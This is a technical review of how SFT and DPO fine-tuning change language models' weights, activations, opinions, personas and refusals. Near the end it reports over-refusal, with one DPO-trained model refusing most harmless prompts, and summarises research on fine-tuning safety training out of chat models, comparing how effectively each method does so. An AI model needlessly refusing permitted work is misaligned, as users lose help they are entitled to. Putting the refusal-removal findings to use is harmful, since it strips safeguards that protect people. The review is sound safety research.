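The learning rate matters as much for SFT as for DPO. Wang and colleagues lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3 and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. The SFT models improved moderately, and the DPO models trained from them improved more. An SFT baseline trained at the usual rate may therefore perform worse than SFT can.

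### Whether DPO updates have a higher rank

The higher effective rank that Nikolich and colleagues found for DPO doesn't hold up well elsewhere. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared several definitions of rank, using full fine-tuning. Weak components contribute substantially to one of these, eRank. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared strengths by the square of the largest, so the strongest component dominates it. For example, a hypothetical update with one component of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1 has an eRank of about 89 and a stable rank of 2.

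The table gives both measures for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as fractions of the maximum possible rank. The random matrix is the difference between two untrained copies of the network.

| Update | eRank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.816 | 0.097 |
| DPO | 0.810 | 0.053 |
| DPO with half the labels swapped | 0.811 | 0.055 |
| Training on text with scrambled word order | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| Random matrix | 0.928 | 0.436 |

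The SFT and DPO updates have almost the same effective rank (eRank), but DPO's has a lower stable rank, meaning it is more concentrated. This contrasts with the earlier result that DPO's update has a higher rank. That result may depend on the learning rates or on the use of LoRA, which capped the rank at 32.

Altaf trained a model with DPO after swapping half the preference labels at random, which left nothing consistent to learn. The update still had the same shape, and lay along the same directions, as the update from real labels. The test covered one model with fairly mild preference training, but it shows that the rank of an update is poor evidence about what a model learned from its preference pairs. Rank measured on the full weights can be just as uninformative. Adding random noise the size of a real update to one model's weights barely changed their effective rank, but cut the model's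 GSM8K accuracy from 60 to 5 per cent.

### How many weights change

DPO appears to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each training stage. DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2 per cent in the 70B version. SFT stages left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

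Rounding is part of the reason. Developers often store weights in bf16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00024 apart, so a stored weight changes only if training moves it by roughly 0.00012. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. Moving it far enough takes about 24 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and about 240 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the software rounds the weight after every step, such small steps never change it. Altaf's first runs had this fault, and 77 to 98 per cent of their weights never changed. Once the software kept the weights in a more precise format, nearly all of them changed.

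*The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted unchanged weights with a more careful test, designed for bf16, and still found a gap, with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights unchanged after SFT and 36 to 92 per cent after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor. Reinforcement learning needs a lower rate because it becomes unstable at the higher rates that SFT tolerates. Both papers focus on reinforcement learning, but a low learning rate should also leave more weights unchanged in DPO.

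Mukherjee and colleagues favour a different explanation, that updates are sparse when the training answers are close to what the model would already write. DPO usually meets this condition because it follows SFT on similar data. They also found sparse updates after SFT on a model's own filtered samples, which fits their explanation and suggests that sparsity is not specific to the DPO loss.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, nonetheless derive sparsity from the loss. They assume that the weights move so little that each pair's gradient stays the same throughout training. The total update is then

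Δθ = Σ AᵢΦᵢ, with Φᵢ = β(∇log π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) − ∇log π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ))

where Aᵢ is the DPO weight w for pair i, added up over training. Because w shrinks as a pair's margin widens, a few difficult pairs come to dominate the sum. When Llama-3-8B trained on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth held 12 per cent of the accumulated weight after one epoch and 52 per cent after three.

The other source of sparsity is the subtraction inside Φ. In the sky example, both answers begin with "It is", so the gradients for those words cancel, leaving only the gradients for the colour and what follows it. Across five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91 to 95 per cent of the entries in Φ were near zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for the corresponding SFT gradients.

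Cancellation at a given point is exact only if the two answers are identical up to that point, and Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that it may disappear for answers with little in common. They assume rather than prove that Φ is sparse, and check this by measurement. The comparison with SFT is also uneven because DPO's gradient, unlike SFT's, includes the factor β. Setting β to 0.1 makes every entry in DPO's gradient ten times smaller, which by itself puts more entries below any fixed cut-off. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a small weight change, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size.

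### Interference between tasks

If DPO changes fewer parameters, updates for different tasks should interfere with one another less. Sasaki and Sato tested this on GPT-2 with an interference score, the inner product of the update for one task and the average gradient for another. The score grows with the size of the gradient as well as its alignment with the update. They also measured how much the tasks overlapped in their most active parameters, the 1 per cent with the largest average gradients.

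| Tasks | GPT-2 size | Interference, SFT | Interference, DPO | Shared active parameters, SFT | Shared active parameters, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 54.9% | 18.9% |
| Helpful and harmless | Medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 49.3% | 11.4% |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback | Small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback | Medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 60.5% | 17.7% |

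The interference score is 11 to 35 times lower with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but DPO's score is multiplied by the factor β. If β was 0.1, a common setting, the score would be only 1.1 to 3.5 times lower without that factor. The share of active parameters, which doesn't depend on scale, was about three to four times lower with DPO. This supports a real difference, but a much smaller one than the interference score suggests.

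Combining the updates for two tasks in a single GPT-2 Medium model also reduced performance less with DPO than with SFT. When the updates for the helpful and harmless tasks were combined, the score on the helpful task was 0.110 lower than the single-task model's with SFT, and 0.027 lower with DPO. Smaller updates interfere with each other less whatever their direction, so comparing SFT and DPO at equal update size would be more informative.

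### Activation changes and run-to-run noise

Training runs with different seeds never give exactly the same activations. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, therefore measured how far SFT and DPO moved Qwen3-1.7B from its starting point and how far apart repeat runs ended up.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of them interpretable, such as one that responds to numbers and markup. For 500 ordinary texts, they recorded which features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22, and kept each model's 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the fraction of all their links that only one of them has. A distance of 0.06 means that about 300 of each model's 10,000 links are missing from the other.

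| Training | Steps | Distance between repeat runs | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29 | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| DPO | 12 | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 |
| DPO | 29 | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| DPO | 60 | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 |

Every SFT run ended up further from the starting model than any two SFT runs were from each other, and the same was true of SFT on Llama-3.1-8B. DPO models were about as far from the starting model as from one another, so most of their displacement could be noise. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a clear change, not as evidence that DPO changed nothing. The measurement is also sensitive to hardware, since rebuilding the links on a different type of GPU shifted them by about as much as changing the seed.

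At 29 steps, the SFT and DPO ranges don't overlap. If the method made no difference, four runs of each would separate completely only once in 35 times. But DPO again had a tenth of SFT's learning rate, and the dropout settings differed, so the result compares two standard recipes rather than the methods alone. In the released Tülu 3 models, the distance was 0.33 for the SFT stage and 0.20 for the DPO stage, so DPO can produce a large shift at production scale. However, there is only one model per stage, with no repeat run for comparison.

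A link can move without the computation changing. Chen and colleagues found that disrupting the features behind the new links affected the SFT model's output. A test of whether the affected features mattered more after SFT gave mixed results, so they claim only a change in structure, not in mechanism.

The choice of measure can also change the apparent size of the effect. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B with SFT on four tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training never fell below 0.96. When a sparse autoencoder converted the same activations into features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. These features switch on only above a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can turn many of them on or off. A comparison that used raw activations for SFT and sparse features for DPO could therefore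 show a difference that came from the measures rather than the training methods.

### How DPO reduces toxic text

Distance and rank don't explain how an internal change alters what a model writes. The best-studied case is toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained language models with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They concluded that DPO leaves the ability to write toxic text in place and learns an "offset", spread across the layers, that bypasses the parts of the network producing such text. They could undo the effect of the training by reactivating those parts.

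This account held that DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of a small set of toxic neurons in the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token position separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's running state. A neuron counts as toxic if its vector points in a direction associated with toxic language.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with activation patching. In each pre-DPO model, they set selected neurons to their average post-DPO activations, then measured how toxic the model's output was on prompts designed to provoke toxicity.

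| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Patching the toxic neurons reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect across four models, with the largest share in GPT-2 Medium, the smallest model. DPO shifted activations slightly across all MLP neurons. Just over half of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after training and the rest contributed more, with a net reduction overall. The neurons' vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between those before and after training.

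The four groups in the table contain the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. They include neurons that point towards toxic language and neurons that point away from it, with positive or negative activations before training. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it. Exceeding it was possible because Yang and colleagues left out the neurons whose contribution rose. Some reduction was likely because they selected neurons by measured contribution, but the result still shows that DPO's effect needs far more than the toxic neurons.

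They also shifted activations directly, according to each neuron's orientation, without using the DPO model's activations or changing any weights. With suitable settings, this matched or beat DPO's reduction in toxicity, though some measures of language quality fell. A broad, shallow shift is therefore enough to reduce toxicity. It is less clear whether this shift is characteristic of DPO. SFT on the non-toxic half of the pairs might lower toxicity in the same way, but this analysis did not include a model trained like that.

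### Following a passage that contradicts memory

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared SFT and DPO starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They studied context grounding, which is whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it remembers. For example, the model might be given a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then asked where the tower is. The score is the share of answers that follow the passage, out of those that clearly follow either the passage or memory. Before training, the model scored 0.558 on 1,089 facts that it knew.

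| Recipe | Training data | Average gain over four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | Ordinary questions with passages | 0.006 |
| SFT, mixed | Conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 0.047 |
| SFT, mostly conflicts | 78% conflicting passages | 0.063 |
| DPO | Preference pairs about conflicting passages | 0.092 |

Gupta and Gupta make clear that the ranking applies to these recipes, because the data and the amount of training varied along with the loss. SFT made two passes over 1,500 examples, while DPO made three passes over 4,500 pairs from another dataset. On new questions from that dataset, DPO raised the score from 0.586 to 0.964, a far larger gain than on the test in the table. They did not run SFT on the chosen answers from DPO's pairs, which would have shown how much of DPO's lead came from the data.

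To find out what training had changed inside the model, researchers switched off its 336 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, one at a time. In every trained model tested this way, at least seven of the eight heads that mattered most for grounding had also been in the top eight before training. A matched task that required recall from memory relied on none of those eight, so the overlap was specific to grounding. The overlap was just as high in the model trained with GRPO, which had hardly improved, so shared heads alone can't explain the gains.

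A test with activations gives stronger evidence. It used the difference between the untrained model's average activations when it followed the passage and when it followed memory. Adding this difference to the untrained model's activations made it follow the passage more often, recovering 35 per cent of DPO's gain with little effect on general ability. Subtracting it from the trained models' activations lowered the share of all test items on which they followed the passage. Relative to subtracting a random direction of equal size, the drop was 0.276 for DPO and 0.405 for SFT on mostly conflicting passages. Some of the drop occurred because the models gave fewer clear answers of either kind. For DPO, 41 per cent of answers were unclear, compared with 27 per cent with the random direction.

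Both methods therefore appear to have strengthened something the starting model could already do, though that model had already been through instruction training. Adding the direction recovered only part of DPO's gain, so training may also have added something that these tests did not detect.

The size of the weight change predicted the change in behaviour poorly. Across ten trained models, the correlation between the two was 0.54, which could be due to chance with so few models. Both SFT controls, which were trained without conflicting passages, had larger weight changes than either DPO model.

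## Effects on opinions, values and persona

Changes in weights predict behaviour poorly, so researchers have to ask a model questions to find out whether SFT or DPO has changed its opinions. The training data matter a great deal, because most collections of answers contain opinions, even if nobody compiled them to teach any.

### Measuring a stance

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances through SFT and then preference training. It used 550 questions on which people disagree, selected from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. There were 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

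At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the averages over a topic's 50 questions gave the model's stance on it. Two researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 per cent of 25,000 answers. The averages measure only the opinions the model writes, although Bhatia and colleagues call them the model's "values".

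### Stances learned in SFT

The SFT stage used four base models (two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3) and two datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. Both are used to teach general instruction following, but they gave the models different opinions.

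On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, mostly within the first 9 per cent of training. SFT on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, in which 72 per cent of WildChat's examples related to the 11 topics were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues found that 62 per cent of a set of 500 neutral WildChat examples were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. The model had therefore learned GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides.

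This fits the SFT loss, which rewards matching the mix of answers in the data. The Alpaca and WildChat runs used the same loss and base model, so the different opinions came from the datasets. WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca, which may have made its effect stronger.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. The table shows how the stance probabilities changed during training on UltraFeedback.

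| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | Support | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

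Their description of this as minimal or no drift is fair for DPO, which changed no probability by more than 0.13, but less so for SimPO, which raised the probability of support for climate action by 0.27. On immigration and climate change, DPO shifted probability from neutral answers mostly to opposition, while SimPO shifted it to support.

A low learning rate alone doesn't explain DPO's small effect on opinions. DPO's rate was half that of SFT, a much smaller gap than in the studies of weights. DPO also ran for about 5,700 steps, nearly as many as SFT on WildChat.

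Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the data. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair and found that it barely differed in most pairs. The answers differed more in length, tone and style. Such pairs give DPO little signal for changing a model's stance, just as the pairs with equal numbers of headings gave it little signal for changing the number of headings.

### Preference pairs with opposite stances

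To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs whose answers disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. They labelled the supportive answers as chosen in one set of training runs and the opposing answers as chosen in the other.

The table gives the change in the chosen stance's probability after DPO, for models that had first had SFT on WildChat.

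| Topic | Llama 3 3B, support chosen | Llama 3 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen3 4B, support chosen | Qwen3 4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 11 topics | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

DPO can change a model's opinions a great deal. It moved the same Llama model to almost complete support for abortion or almost complete opposition to it, depending on which responses were labelled as preferred.

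Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favours and moves it only part of the way towards others. Their main example is Llama on immigration, where training towards support raised support by 0.53 and training towards opposition raised opposition by 0.46. The difference is small, and some other topics don't fit the conclusion. On climate change, training towards opposition lowered the probability of supporting action by 0.40, so the SFT model must have supported it with at least that probability. Opposition rose by 0.57 in that run, more than support rose in the other, although support had less room to rise. On five topics, opposition rose by more than 0.5, which made it the majority stance. Qwen fits the conclusion better, because it moved further towards support than towards opposition on nine of the 11 topics.

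They argue that the asymmetry arises because DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen answer likely. However, the weight in the DPO loss starts at 0.5 for every pair. A simpler explanation is that DPO changes odds relative to the reference, and multiplying low odds adds little probability. Suppose an SFT model supports a policy 30 per cent of the time, opposes it 2 per cent of the time and is otherwise neutral. Multiplying the odds of a supportive answer by 20 raises support to 90 per cent, but doing the same for an opposing answer raises opposition to only 29 per cent.

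Neutral answers are an example of the "other" answers that the DPO loss leaves undetermined. The synthetic pairs compared only support with opposition, so they contained no ranking of neutrality against either. In Llama, neutral answers became less common in almost every case. In Qwen, training towards opposition to climate action lowered the probability of support by 0.37, but most of that went to neutrality, which gained 0.28, while opposition gained only 0.08.

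PPO and SimPO changed stances less than DPO on the same pairs. When the chosen responses supported immigration, Llama's support for it didn't change with PPO and rose by 0.15 with SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's explicit KL penalty and SimPO's fixed target margin. However, DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

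Results for models that had SFT on Alpaca are harder to use because the paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen, which is almost certainly an error. Whichever model the figures belong to, they conflict with the claim that PPO largely preserves a model's opinions, since PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42, compared with 0.11 for DPO.

The paper also states that a smaller β holds DPO closer to the reference model. This may be a mistake, because in the standard objective a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, and the paper describes β in PPO the same way.

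### Whether SFT or its data set the opinions

The label swap is the strongest part of the study. Both runs used the same prompts, answers, starting model and settings, so the opposite changes in stance came from the labels.

The synthetic pairs could have had a larger effect than the ordinary pairs partly because they gave the model more training on the 11 topics, and not only because of the wider gap in stance. The synthetic prompts all related to these topics, whereas UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF cover many kinds of request.

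Bhatia and colleagues call SFT the dominant driver of a model's values, and note that a later analysis of Google's Gemini reports a similar pattern for safety. Their experiments support this for the usual pipeline with the usual datasets. SFT came first, changed a base model that had no settled way of answering, and used data with a clear lean. Ordinary preference training came second and used pairs that differed little in stance. No model was given SFT on only the supportive or only the opposing answers from the synthetic pairs, so the study can't show which method changes opinions more when both use data that takes a side.

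### Effects on other values

Training a model to favour one value may also change others. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measured these side effects using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The theory sorts 56 specific values, such as wealth, curiosity and politeness, into ten broad ones, such as power, security and hedonism.

One study used 264 generated scenes of everyday life in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 values, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, giving 29,568 actions. In one scene, a father makes breakfast while his wife gets ready for work. Pouring plenty of syrup on his pancakes expresses hedonism, and forgoing his coffee to look after the children goes against it. The model being tested rated each action on a five-point scale before and after training.

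Chen and Shen report two main measures. The "gain" is the change in the average score for the value that training targets. The "tax" is the extent to which changes in the ten broad values rise and fall together across the samples. To calculate the tax, they square the correlation for every pair of values, add the squares, divide by ten and take the square root. The tax includes all these correlations, whether the changes are desirable or not.

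As printed, the formula includes each value's correlation with itself, which would make the tax at least 1. The reported results are close to 0.12, so Chen and Shen presumably left out these self-correlations. If so, a tax of 0.12 means two values typically had a correlation of about 0.04.

One comparison of SFT and DPO used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Both methods used LoRA at rank 32, the same maximum text length and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, so the comparison avoids the large gap in learning rate that complicates many others. One set of runs was meant to strengthen security as a value, and the others to suppress power, stimulation or hedonism. The table gives averages over the saved checkpoints of each run.

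| Target value | Checkpoints, SFT / DPO | Gain, SFT | Gain, DPO | Tax, SFT | Tax, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 / 6 | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Stimulation | 6 / 6 | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Security | 6 / 6 | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Hedonism | 1 / 4 | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |

Chen and Shen conclude that SFT achieves a higher gain with little extra tax, while DPO reaches similar or higher gains with a higher tax. The averages only partly support this. SFT had a much higher gain for stimulation, but for power its gain was close to zero at every checkpoint after the first, and DPO did better. DPO had a higher tax for power and security, but the two methods had almost the same tax for the other values. For security, both methods moved the model in the wrong direction.

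The gains for the suppressed values are also hard to interpret. Chen and Shen treat a positive gain as success, but their formula subtracts the score before training from the score after it, so successful suppression should produce a negative gain. They may have reversed the sign for these values without saying so.

The checkpoints are also few, and six from a single run can't show how much a second run would differ. In the power runs, DPO's tax ranged from 0.122 to 0.158, overlapping with SFT's range of 0.099 to 0.128. When Chen and Shen recalculated the tax for their prompting experiments on random subsets of scenes, its standard deviation was 0.01 to 0.02, about as large as the gaps between SFT and DPO.

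Changing β from 0.01 to 0.5 left the average gain at about 0.015, which suggests that these DPO runs barely changed the target value. Prompting was often more effective than training. With a few examples of the desired decisions in the prompt, the same model gained 0.50 to 0.56 for stimulation and 0.12 to 0.16 for security.

SFT and DPO used the same learning rate and adapter, but the content of the training data could still explain the results. The paper doesn't describe which answers SFT imitated or which pairs DPO compared. If the DPO pairs showed a clearer contrast for power than for stimulation, for example, that alone could change which method did better.

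### Responses to a persona

Users also ask models to answer as a particular kind of person, and training can change how much the description of that person affects the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured this with short statements such as "You accept moderate risk", followed by a question with two options, A and B. They changed one attribute at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of A over B. The study covered 57 attributes, from age and occupation to religious belief and sleep quality.

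They then tested whether multiplying all the effects measured before a training stage by a single number could predict the effects after it. If a stage doubled the model's responsiveness to every attribute, a multiplier of 2 would predict the new effects perfectly. The table gives the squared prediction error left by the best multiplier, as a percentage of the squared error from assuming that nothing changed.

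| Released models | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

In all three model families, multiplying every effect by the same number describes the changes from DPO much better than the changes from SFT, which were uneven. In OLMo-3, for example, SFT strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

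Small changes might be easier to predict with one multiplier, which could favour DPO if it changed less. The OLMo-3 results make this explanation less likely, because the total change was almost the same in both stages, at 0.89 times the size of the original effects for SFT and 0.87 times for DPO. DPO made OLMo-3's effects about 1.8 times as large overall in log-odds, so a persona that had moved the odds from even to 2:1 would now move them to about 3.5:1. DPO may simply have made the model more confident in its answers, which would increase all the log-odds together.

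Training can change the effects of some attributes much more than others even when a single multiplier leaves only 22 to 31 per cent of the error. In an invented example, two attributes have effects of 1.0 and 0.5 before training, and 1.8 and 0.5 afterwards. The best single multiplier, 1.64, still removes 80 per cent of the squared error because the larger effect counts for more in the calculation. Zhou and colleagues therefore reject the idea that DPO only rescales responses to personas.

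The evidence comes from released models, so the data changed between stages along with the method. SFT also had to turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests, whereas DPO began with a model that already did so. A second round of SFT might have scaled the existing effects fairly evenly too, and results from these models can't rule that out.

Models that respond more strongly to personas can be less realistic. Zhou and colleagues also compared models' answers with US survey data from different groups of people. In six of eight comparisons, the checkpoint that responded more strongly to personas matched the survey answers less well, and it was always one that had been trained further. Dividing each model's log-odds by a suitable constant removed nearly all of this disadvantage. This scaling couldn't correct the direction of differences between groups, which the models got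 right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time. These comparisons don't separate SFT from DPO, but they suggest that an effect like OLMo-3's increase under DPO could make simulated people too extreme even if it left the differences between them in the right order.

### Playing a character who changes

Role-play data can teach a model to keep one persona or to change it at the right time. In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from novels that tests whether a model portrays a character correctly at different points in the story. In one question, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. The model playing Harry is expected to refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and accept near the end.

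Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters were trained on 12 novels and tested on 1,754 questions from five others. The models first had SFT on the correct answers, then DPO on pairs in which the rejected answer suited the same character at a different point in the story. For example, both answers to a question for Don Quixote might keep his chivalrous manner, but only the chosen one would show the repentance he feels near the end. Such pairs suit DPO, which depends on how the two answers differ, because they isolate the change that the model has to learn.

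Before training, the 32B model scored about 50 out of 100 when given a description of the character's development up to the current chapter. SFT raised the score to between 57 and 58 (the paper's figures differ slightly), and DPO raised it to about 60. A language model judged the answers, and its scores closely matched human annotators' scores on a sample of 50.

The DPO model had a narrow advantage over the SFT model, giving the better answer on 940 of 1,750 questions (54 per cent). The SFT model did better on scenes taken directly from the novels, and the DPO model did better when the character faced a new situation in the same world or a different one. Song and colleagues suggest that SFT mostly teaches the model what a character's answers have in common, such as their manner of speech, whereas DPO teaches it what distinguishes one stage of the story from another.

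The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The DPO model had more training than the SFT model, and that training included answers marked as wrong for that point in the story. An extra round of SFT on the chosen answers would show how much of the improvement came from more training. Song and colleagues took the rejected answers from the same character at another time. Running DPO with rejected answers from other characters instead would show whether the improvement on new situations depends on that contrast.

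## Effects on refusals and harmful behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Testing a model only on harmful requests can mislead, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Comparisons of SFT and DPO therefore need to count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers.

### Adding refusals in Singlish

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, tried to reduce toxic output in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They trained SEA-Lion, an eight-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages, on prompts built around comments from Singaporean forums. For unsafe prompts, they used refusals written by GPT-4o as the chosen answers and SEA-Lion's original answers as the rejected ones. For safe prompts, they kept SEA-Lion's original answer and had no second answer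 to compare it with.

DPO needs pairs of answers, so the DPO runs used only the unsafe prompts. SFT and a third method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), could also learn from the ordinary answers to safe prompts. Like DPO, KTO uses a reference model, but it learns from single answers marked good or bad. The table gives results on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts |
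|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| KTO | 76.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

DPO made the model refuse more than two-thirds of the safe prompts, but the last two rows suggest that the training data caused much of this. Removing the safe prompts from KTO's training data raised needless refusals from 1.0 to 30.6 per cent, slightly above the rate for DPO after the same SFT stage. The preferred response in every DPO pair was a refusal, so refusing more often lowered the loss whatever the prompt.

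Developers could give DPO the missing examples of when not to refuse by pairing each ordinary answer to a safe prompt with a needless refusal as the rejected answer. Lim and colleagues didn't try this. They also didn't run SFT on the refusals alone, which would show whether SFT makes a model refuse too much when given the same restricted data.

The toxicity results are weaker evidence of a difference between the methods than they seem. After SFT, 98.5 per cent of answers to unsafe prompts counted as refusals and 9.8 per cent as toxic, so at least 8.3 per cent counted as both. Most of the "toxic" answers were therefore refusals, which the classifier may have flagged because they repeated offensive words. According to the paper's abstract, toxicity fell by 99 per cent, but the fall from 50.5 to 8.7 per cent with SFT and KTO is a reduction of 83 per cent.

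DPO also produced fewer toxic answers than SFT on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups (6.1 per cent against 9.8 per cent). A model that refuses most harmless requests has an advantage on such a test.

### Removing refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train its refusals away. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how much different methods weakened the safety training of four chat models. Their unsafety score is the share of 1,900 harmful questions that the chat model answered unsafely, as judged by a majority vote of three language models. The vote matched human labels on 84 per cent of a sample of 200 answers.

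The comparison included odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and has no reference model.

| Model | Before | SFT with LoRA | Full SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
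| Average | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

SFT removed more safe behaviour than DPO on average, but its learning rate was nearly seven times as high. SFT with LoRA also lowered the models' average score on general ability tests from 74.7 to 68.5, while DPO left it at 75.7, so the SFT runs may simply have changed the models more. The effect on safety also depended on the form of SFT. IA3, which trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, reached an average unsafety score of 0.36, below DPO's.

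DPO and ORPO make a better comparison because the models were trained with the same pairs, learning rate and LoRA settings. ORPO's average score was 0.75, compared with 0.42 for DPO. This fits the view that directly raising the probability of target answers is an effective way to remove refusals, but ORPO also lacks DPO's reference model, which could explain some of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the results is that SFT and ORPO train the model to write unsafe answers, whereas DPO can reduce the loss just by making refusals less likely. A model trained with DPO may therefore give a hesitant reply that neither refuses nor complies.

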